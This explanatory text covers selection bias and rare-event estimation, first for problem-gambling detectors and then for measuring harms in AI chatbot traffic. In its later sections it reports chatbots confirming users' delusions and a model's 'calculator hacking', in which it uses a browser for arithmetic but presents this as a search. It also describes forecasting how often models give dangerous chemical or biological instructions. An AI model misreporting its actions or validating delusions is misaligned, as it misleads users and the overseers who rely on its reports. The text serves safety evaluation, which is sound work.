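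A sample can miss the true base rate because of chance error or selection error. Chance error shrinks as the sample grows. Selection error arises when people with the outcome are more or less likely than others to end up in the data, and collecting more data in the same way does not reduce it.

Suppose the operator emails the PGSI questions to all of its one million customers and 2.2% reply, as at bwin. The operator receives 22,000 replies, far more than any earlier calculation for the test set required. Suppose also that problem gamblers, who make up 2% of customers, are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share of the replies is $0.04/(0.04 + 0.98)$, or 3.9%, however many people reply. The table shows the 95% interval an analyst would typically calculate from samples of different sizes.

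| Replies | Random sample | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 2.9% to 5.3% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 3.4% to 4.5% |
| 22,000 | 1.8% to 2.2% | 3.7% to 4.2% |

With 100 volunteers, the interval is so wide that it still includes the true 2%. With 22,000, it is narrow and wrong.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error. Let $Y$ be 1 for a problem gambler and 0 for anyone else, and let $R$ be 1 for a customer who replies and 0 for one who does not. There are $N$ customers and $n$ replies, so the average of $R$ is the response rate $f = n/N$. The share of problem gamblers among the replies is the average of $RY$ divided by the average of $R$. Subtracting the true share gives

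$$\text{error} = \frac{\overline{RY}}{\overline{R}} - \overline{Y} = \frac{\overline{RY} - \overline{R}\,\overline{Y}}{\overline{R}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, Y)}{f}$$

The covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ between replying and being a problem gambler, multiplied by the standard deviations of $R$ and $Y$. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Writing $\sigma$ for that of $Y$ and simplifying gives

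$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

This is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully. For the operator, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.14$. With a correlation of 0.02,

$$\text{error} = 0.02 \times \sqrt{\frac{978{,}000}{22{,}000}} \times 0.14 \approx 0.019$$

A true base rate of 2% therefore appears as about 3.9%. A correlation of only 0.02 here means that 4.3% of problem gamblers reply, compared with 2.2% of other customers, which is almost exactly the twofold difference assumed above.

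To see how little the replies reveal about the base rate, compare them with a random sample of $m$ people, whose typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size:

$$m = \frac{n}{(N-n)\,\rho^2} = \frac{22{,}000}{978{,}000 \times 0.0004} \approx 56$$

The 22,000 volunteers are no better than 56 randomly drawn customers for estimating the base rate. They may still be useful for other purposes, because about 850 of them are problem gamblers, while a random sample of 56 would probably contain one or none.

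Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation between being sampled and the value being measured tiny, typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a population of size $N$, or 0.001 for a million customers. Volunteers do not become more representative just because the population is larger. If the correlation stays the same while $N$ grows, the error grows relative to the error of a random sample with the same response rate. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

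A very high response rate would solve the problem. With the same correlation of 0.02, an estimate based on replies from 99% of the operator's customers would be off by only 0.03 percentage points. But *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) warns that the accuracy of a 99% sample is a misleading guide to samples that are merely big. If half of the customers replied, their 500,000 answers would be about as accurate as 2,500 random ones.

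The operator would do better to spend its money on getting responses from a smaller sample. If it picked 500 customers at random and persuaded all of them to answer, the typical error would be 0.6 percentage points, a third of the error from the volunteer sample. Full response is unrealistic, but if reminders and payments reduced the difference in response rates from twofold to 1.2-fold, the measured base rate would still fall from 3.9% to 2.4%.

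### The vaccination surveys

The best-known demonstration comes from surveys that asked Americans whether they had received a covid-19 vaccine. *Are We There Yet?* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them and found that the two largest were biased: Delphi-Facebook (about 250,000 responses a week), the Census Bureau's Household Pulse (about 75,000) and Axios-Ipsos (about 1,000). Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that by the end of May 2021, Delphi-Facebook's estimate of the vaccination rate was 70%, compared with 53% in official records. Household Pulse's estimate was 14 percentage points too high.

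A random sample of 250,000 responses would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. An error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of about nine people. Jesus College, Oxford made a similar comparison, with 10 people, when it announced the study. Because the country has roughly 250 million adults, Meng's identity gives a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering, half of what the operator's example assumes.

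The researchers could measure this error because the government counted vaccinations. Meng stresses that nobody can estimate the correlation from the replies alone, since they contain no information about people who did not reply. The operator has no official count of problem gamblers, but it has account records for everyone, so it can compare customers who answered with those who did not on deposits, losses, age and past self-exclusions. Large differences are a clear warning that the replies are unrepresentative, but small ones are only mildly reassuring, because two customers with identical accounts may differ in how willing they are to discuss their gambling.

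Survey figures from elsewhere are a cruder benchmark. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2024) analysed casino players from Britain, Canada and Spain who chose to fill in the PGSI. Among the British players, 26.4% scored 8 or more. They contrast this with national estimates of 2.5% to 2.8% and attribute the gap to self-selection. If 2.5% were the true rate among these players, problem gamblers would have had to be 14 times as likely as others to take part. However, the national estimates cover all adults, and problem gambling is far more common among casino players. If the true rate were instead 16% to 20%, in line with earlier estimates for people who play online casino games or slots, problem gamblers would have had to be only 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely to take part.

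### When selection harms a predictor

A sample with a biased base rate can still produce a good model. If heavy depositors are overrepresented among the replies, the model can still estimate the right risk for each type of account, as with the deliberate oversampling described earlier, provided that problem gamblers and other customers with the same account data are equally likely to reply.

If problem gamblers are twice as likely as other customers to reply, regardless of their account data, the model ranks customers correctly but roughly doubles a typical customer's predicted risk. The intercept correction for case-control studies fixes this if the analysts know the true base rate.

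The worst damage occurs when replying depends on the outcome and the account data in combination. Suppose a fifth of all customers have set a deposit limit, and that problem gamblers are no more likely than others to have done so. Setting a limit is then useless as a predictor. But problem gamblers who have set one may be more aware of their problem and more willing to answer questions about it. If 8% of them reply, compared with 2% of everyone else, the operator gets these results:

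| | Set a limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gamblers who reply | 320 | 320 |
| Other customers who reply | 3,920 | 15,680 |
| Apparent risk | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| True risk | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A model trained on these replies will learn that customers with a limit have almost four times the risk of those without one. Testing it on other replies from the same survey will not expose the mistake. Flagging everyone with a limit would appear to catch 50% of problem gamblers, but it actually catches 20%.

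Published models may have a similar problem. Hopfgartner and colleagues note that in the first casino study by Auer and Griffiths, 46% of problem gamblers had excluded themselves at some point, compared with 12% of other players. The players in that study found the questionnaire on the casino's responsible-gambling page, which people considering self-exclusion are especially likely to visit. Recruitment probably does not fully explain the link between problem gambling and self-exclusion, since Perrot and colleagues found corresponding rates of 31% and 4% among French gamblers, but the strength of the link across the whole customer base is uncertain.

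Cleaning the data can also make a sample less representative. Hopfgartner and colleagues began with 6,352 completed questionnaires and kept 1,743, discarding everyone who took less than a minute. They did this because an implausible number of people had the maximum score of 27, and most of them had rushed. They found that cut-offs of 40 or 50 seconds made no practical difference. But someone who has never had a gambling problem can truthfully answer "never" nine times in well under a minute. The rule removed an especially large share of people who scored 0 as well as those who scored 27, so the remaining sample may contain too few players without gambling problems.

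### What weighting can and cannot repair

Analysts often try to correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. This works when the variables used for weighting explain why problem gamblers are over-represented. Suppose that a tenth of the million customers play heavily and 11% of them are problem gamblers, while the rate among the rest is 1%, so the overall rate is 2%. If 4% of heavy players and 2% of the others reply, there are again 22,000 replies, of which 2.8% come from problem gamblers. Weighting the heavy players back to a tenth of the total gives an estimate of exactly 2%.

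Now suppose that problem gamblers in each group are also twice as likely to reply as other people in the same group. The weighted estimate becomes 3.8%, because weights based on how much people play cannot correct for differences among people who play the same amount. Deliberate oversampling avoids this problem, at least if most of the people selected respond, because the operator sets each customer's chance of selection and so knows the right weights.

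Weighting also has a cost. According to Meng, unequal weights multiply the error by

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{CV^2}{1-f}}$$

unless they reduce the correlation. Here $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. If the two are equal, the operator's error grows by 42%, so the weights must cut the correlation by at least 30% just to break even. Meng accepts that weighting often reduces error, but sees little hope that it could make a large volunteer sample as good as a random one.

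### Checking subgroups

Even a random sample can hide poor performance in a small group. Measuring a sensitivity of 75% to within five percentage points takes 289 problem gamblers, or a sample of 14,450 people at a 2% base rate. If women make up 10% of the operator's customers and have the same base rate, that sample would include about 29 female problem gamblers, and the margin of error for women would be 16 points. Measuring sensitivity for women to within five points would take a random sample of 144,500 people, ten times as many.

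Since the operator already knows its customers' sex, it can avoid most of this expense by sampling extra women. Labelling about 13,000 more women would bring their number to 14,450 and the total sample to about 27,500 people. The same approach works for age groups and products, but not for characteristics the operator does not record, such as ethnicity or income.

Gamblers care about such differences. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, showed 107 Canadian online gamblers bar charts of the error rates of 36 imaginary detectors. Some detectors had error rates 20 percentage points higher for one age group than for the other. On a seven-point scale, participants rated detectors that did worse for older people about 0.8 points less fair, and those that did worse for younger people 0.7 points less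 fair. By the participants' standards, a detector needed a sensitivity of at least 73.71% and a specificity of at least 69.39% to be ready for real use.

By design, the charts did not show how common gambling problems are. At a 2% base rate, a detector that just met both minimums would raise about 20 false alarms for every problem gambler it caught. Participants might have demanded higher specificity if they had known that.

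Detecting a 20-point gap in sensitivity between two age groups, say 85% and 65%, takes about 70 positive cases in each. Detecting a 10-point gap, between 80% and 70%, takes about 290 in each, or 14,500 people per group at a 2% base rate. An operator with only 100 positive cases would probably miss a difference that its customers consider unfair.

How actively customers play deserves a separate check. Ghaharian and colleagues warn that a model may do little more than distinguish regular players from occasional ones. Suppose 90% of problem gamblers and 50% of other customers have played in the past month. A model using only this information would have an AUC of 0.70 across all customers but 0.5 among those who had played. Hopfgartner and colleagues suspect that inactive players inflated the AUC of 0.84 for a model trained on gamblers in Quebec. Gamblers needed to have placed only one bet in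 the previous 12 months to be included.

### Other products, operators and countries

A sample can represent one company's customers well but another's poorly. Ghaharian and colleagues cite evidence that models transfer poorly between gambling brands, and describe one way this could happen. Some Australian sites let players cancel a withdrawal and gamble the money instead. A model trained on their data might rely heavily on cancelled withdrawals, but Britain has banned them, so British accounts would have none. Companies also record the same events differently, with some entering winning bets as negative amounts and others as positive.

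There is evidence that models for a single type of gambling, such as lotteries or sports betting, outperform general ones. But separate models divide the positive cases, so an operator with the 204 positive cases it needs for one logistic regression would have only about 68 for each of three products.

To test whether models transfer between countries, Hopfgartner and colleagues trained five types of model on players from two countries and tested them on the third. They then trained the models on 70% of the players from all three countries and tested them on the rest. The table shows the AUC of the best model in each case, with 95% intervals calculated from the approximate number of people in each test set.

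| Country tested | Players (scoring 8 or more) | Trained without its data | Trained with its data | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 105 (37) | 0.66 (0.55 to 0.77) | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.91) | 1 of 5 |
| Great Britain | 1,285 (339) | 0.64 (0.61 to 0.68) | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.76) | 5 of 5 |
| Spain | 353 (102) | 0.61 (0.54 to 0.67) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.77) | 4 of 5 |

The paper concludes that models generalise weakly to a new country and that local data improve them. The first conclusion is reasonable, since even the best models lost much of their usefulness abroad, but the second is less secure. For Canada, four of the five models did worse when the training data included Canadians, and the test set had only about 11 Canadian problem gamblers. For Britain, all five improved when the training data included British players, but adding them also increased the training set from 458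 people to about 1,220 across all three countries, so more data from anywhere might have helped as much.

An operator that buys a detector developed abroad should therefore test the detector on its own customers before relying on it. The 289 positive cases for measuring sensitivity are enough for this test, but training a new model on local data alone would require a second set of labels.

### Drift over time

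Customers, games and laws change, so a sample that was representative when the operator collected it gradually becomes unrepresentative. Ajhari and colleagues list this drift among the recurring limitations in their review of gambling detection systems. The bwin data, long used as an informal benchmark, describe people who gambled in 2005, before smartphones.

To measure how quickly models become outdated, researchers tested the same models on users of Quebec's gambling website in 2019 and again 30 months later. The two accounts seem to disagree. Murch and Kairouz reported that sensitivity stayed at about 82%, while specificity rose from 72.20% to 73.94%. But Murch, Kairouz and French (2023), in *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models*, found significant changes in both measures and restored the earlier performance by choosing new thresholds.

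The stable figures are most likely the ones obtained with the new thresholds. If so, the near-identical sensitivities are not evidence of stability, because the researchers could choose a threshold that reproduced the old value. The specificity is more informative. At the same sensitivity, the models wrongly flagged slightly fewer people than before, so they still separated the two groups about as well.

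A model can keep its ability to rank customers while its threshold becomes badly wrong. The operator's model has an AUC of 0.75, and its threshold catches 75% of problem gamblers with a specificity of 61%. If a new payment method led everyone to make more deposits, raising every customer's score by 0.3 standard deviations, the order of the customers and the AUC would stay the same. But sensitivity would rise to 84%, specificity would fall to 49%, and the share of customers flagged would go from 40% to 51%.

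Murch and colleagues also found that the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and sensitivity, had increased. This may not mean the models had improved, because precision rises with the base rate, and both the account data and the PGSI scores had shifted since 2019. New thresholds did not return this measure to its earlier level, since it covers all thresholds.

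The operator can monitor the account data for drift every month without new labels, by checking whether the distribution of scores or the share of customers flagged has changed. It could move the threshold to keep that share constant, but that would hide a real increase in gambling problems. The operator needs new PGSI answers to distinguish such an increase from a harmless change in how people pay. To re-estimate its detector's sensitivity every year with the same margin as before, it needs about 14,450 new labels each time.

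## Counting rare harms in conversations with AI chatbots

Some harms are far rarer than problem gambling. Companies that run AI chatbots want to know how many of their users show signs of psychosis or plan suicide, and how often a chatbot makes matters worse. These companies can easily collect enough conversations, but they have far more than people could read. An AI system therefore usually labels the conversations, and its errors are the main problem.

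### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the rates have not changed, about 630,000 people a week are in the first group and about 1.35 million are in the second.

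OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, and outside clinicians reviewed them. OpenAI gives no sample size, no margin of error and no error rates for the system that flags conversations, but it warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on scales from "none" to "severe".

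The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", for example when Claude confirms a user's delusion. Opus found it in about 1,140 conversations (0.076%). Opus also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted for them.

| Developer | What the rate measures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
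| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Not given |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | 0.01% | Not given |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Not given |
| OpenAI | Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Not given |
| OpenAI | Weekly users who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Not given |
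| Anthropic | Conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 0.072% to 0.080% (calculated) |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which a user seems to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which a user seems to have taken an action against their own values | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% |

These rates are hard to compare because they count different things. If someone sends 200 messages in a week and mentions suicide in one, the user rate counts that person, while the message rate counts only one of the 200 messages. OpenAI's figures describe the user's state of mind, while Anthropic's 0.076% mostly describes what the chatbot did.

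Anthropic's intervals are very narrow, but they account only for chance in sampling the conversations. They don't account for labeling errors, so they would be just as narrow if half the labels were wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### Why the labeller's errors dominate

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations involves some harm, and an AI labeller catches 99% of these. The table shows what the labeller would flag in 100,000 conversations, 100 of which involve the harm.

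| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Measured rate | Share of flagged conversations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 999 | 1.10% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99 | 100 | 0.20% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99 | 10 | 0.11% | 91% |

When the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a labeller with 99% specificity raises about ten false alarms for each true case, and the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate. At 1 in 10,000, which is OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each true case. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but it does not say whether it corrected its estimates for them.

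A new version of the labeller can also create a false trend. If its specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.85%, the measured rate would rise by a quarter even if the conversations had not changed.

Anthropic's labeller must have a very high specificity. It rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for reality distortion, so its false-alarm rate in this traffic was at most about 0.076%, even if every one of those ratings was wrong. This upper limit does not show how many of the 1,140 flagged conversations were real cases.

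The validation study doesn't establish Opus's false-alarm rate either. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement on the second measure, although it inflates the number of severe cases. Even if Opus had made no false alarms in the 50 conversations, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, about 80 times the rate it was measuring.

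The first model also discards some conversations it should keep. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations labelled moderate or severe became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They used the same labeller throughout, but the data were conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. As models improve, users may have fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so troubling conversations could make up a growing share of rated conversations without becoming more common overall.

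### Correcting the rate with human checks

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges, meaning language models that label or grade text. To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people label a calibration set that the judge has also labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

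$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the true rate, $q$ is the share that the judge flags among $n$ conversations, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of cases and non-cases that people have checked. The first term is close to zero because the judge can label millions of conversations cheaply. The third term is tiny for a rare harm because $p^2$ is one in a million when $p$ is 1 in 1,000. The precision therefore depends almost entirely on $m_0$, the number of non-cases checked.

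Suppose the developers want to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, using a judge with 99% sensitivity.

| Judge's specificity | Non-cases that people must check |
|---|---|
| 99% | 158,000 |
| 99.9% | 15,700 |
| 99.99% | 1,570 |

If the developers ignored the judge and had people label a random sample, about 15,400 conversations would give the same margin. Using a judge with 99% specificity therefore makes the task ten times as large. Lee and colleagues derive when a judge helps in general. With 99% sensitivity and specificity, it helps only if the true rate is above about 1%. As a rough guide for rarer harms, the judge's false-alarm rate has to be lower than the rate of the harm.

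The last row of the table is too optimistic. A judge with 99.99% specificity would probably raise no false alarms in 1,570 non-cases, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.19% for its false-alarm rate, almost twice the rate of the harm. Lowering that limit to 0.05% takes about 6,000 non-cases without a false alarm.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on common outcomes. In simulations with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the uncorrected 95% intervals hardly ever contained the true rate, while the corrected ones did so about 95% of the time. They also tried seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

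For rare harms, it is much more efficient to draw the human checks from the same traffic the AI judge screens and to sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately. This is two-phase sampling, with the judge as the first phase. The judge with 99% specificity, for example, flags 1.1% of conversations. If people read 1,000 of these and find 90 real cases, flagged conversations contribute 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, with a margin of about 0.02 points. If they also read 6,000 unflagged conversations and find no cases, the judge is missing at most another 0.05 points. Those 7,000 checks give an interval about as wide as 15,400 random ones would.

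In Anthropic's study, reading 200 of the 1,140 conversations rated severe would have been enough to estimate the share of real cases to within seven percentage points, but privacy rules prevented anyone at the company from reading the sampled conversations. The human labels came from conversations on which users had submitted feedback, with severe cases deliberately overrepresented. A judge's specificity may be much lower on such difficult material than in ordinary traffic, and correcting Anthropic's 0.076% rate with any specificity below 99.92% would make it negative.

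Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, but people also make mistakes. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations were desirable. If readers wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as cases, a true rate of 0.1% would appear to be about 0.2%. Having a second person review every positive label would remove many of these errors and take little work, because there are so few positives.

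*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports a rate from an AI judge state whether the rate is corrected, how large the calibration set was, and which sources of chance the interval covers. It also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and advises researchers who compare two chatbots not to assume that the judge is equally accurate on both. OpenAI's October figures would be much more useful if the company had followed this advice.

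### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

Before releasing a model, developers also want to know how often it will respond badly. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance of not seeing it in 1,000 random trials is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. Over ten million uses, the failure would happen about 1,000 times.

Developers need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 trials. OpenAI describes a test on its alignment blog that used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. A test of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. One example would give only a very rough idea of the rate, and the AI judge might have flagged it by mistake.

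### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Language models generate text partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a dangerous one on another.

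Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, typically 100 to 1,000.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability $P$, either by generating many answers or by calculating the model's probability of giving a specific answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is (1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on).
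5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

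Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the single riskiest query has a probability of 0.1%. A developer who generated one answer per query would almost certainly see no failures. Between the riskiest 1 in 100 queries and the riskiest 1 in 1,000, the probability rises from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, so the exponent shrinks to three-quarters of its size. According to the method, it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries.

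| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI system wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results.

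The extreme-value method's forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

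The researchers also forecast how common high-risk queries would be, counting a query as high-risk if its elicitation probability exceeded a chosen threshold. The extreme-value method was typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method by a factor of at least 2,000.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

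False alarms would again be a problem if a developer used an AI judge to label the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, a query with a true elicitation probability of 0.01% would appear to have a probability of about 0.11%, which would make the fitted line wrong.

The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test sample. The experiments ensured this by drawing both from the same pool. Real users may discover new tricks or start using a better model for new purposes, and the study did not test how accurate forecasts remain after such changes. The study also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many queries as a test contains. The method forecasts what a model will do, so it cannot estimate how many users are suicidal.

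### Difficult prompts and random samples

Most safety tests use prompts that are likely to cause failures, because failures are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. That leaves roughly 90 failures, enough to compare two models and to study what went wrong. Only 0.05% of ordinary messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so even if the model failed equally often in ordinary conversations about suicide, finding 90 failures by random sampling would require checking about two million messages.

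OpenAI chose the conversations behind the 9% failure rate because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average ChatGPT use. Weights can correct for the deliberate oversampling of high-scoring gamblers, but not for this selection, because nobody knows what share of real conversations each prompt represents.

OpenAI has since tried a method based on random samples, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The developers take random conversations with an existing model, remove its last response, and have the new model write a replacement. An AI judge labels the replacements for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will behave badly after release. Once the model is released, the developers run the same judge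 on real conversations with it to check the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of some behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from random conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, while forecasts from OpenAI's difficult prompts did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance.

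Predicting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2, or 21 times higher. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it usually did better when rates changed substantially.

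Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how web searches worked, rather than to changes in what users asked. This is encouraging for forecasts based on past conversations, at least over the few months between releases. However, the same AI judge labelled the conversations before and after release. If it raises false alarms at a steady rate, they inflate both the forecast and the rate measured after release, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it is.

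Random samples still usually miss the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so developers have to search for it with difficult prompts.

Difficult prompts also help to check the AI judge. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains the harm, people would have to read about 139,000 random conversations to find the 139 true cases needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. A set of difficult prompts can supply those cases in an afternoon, but the judge's sensitivity may be higher or lower on them than on cases from ordinary use.
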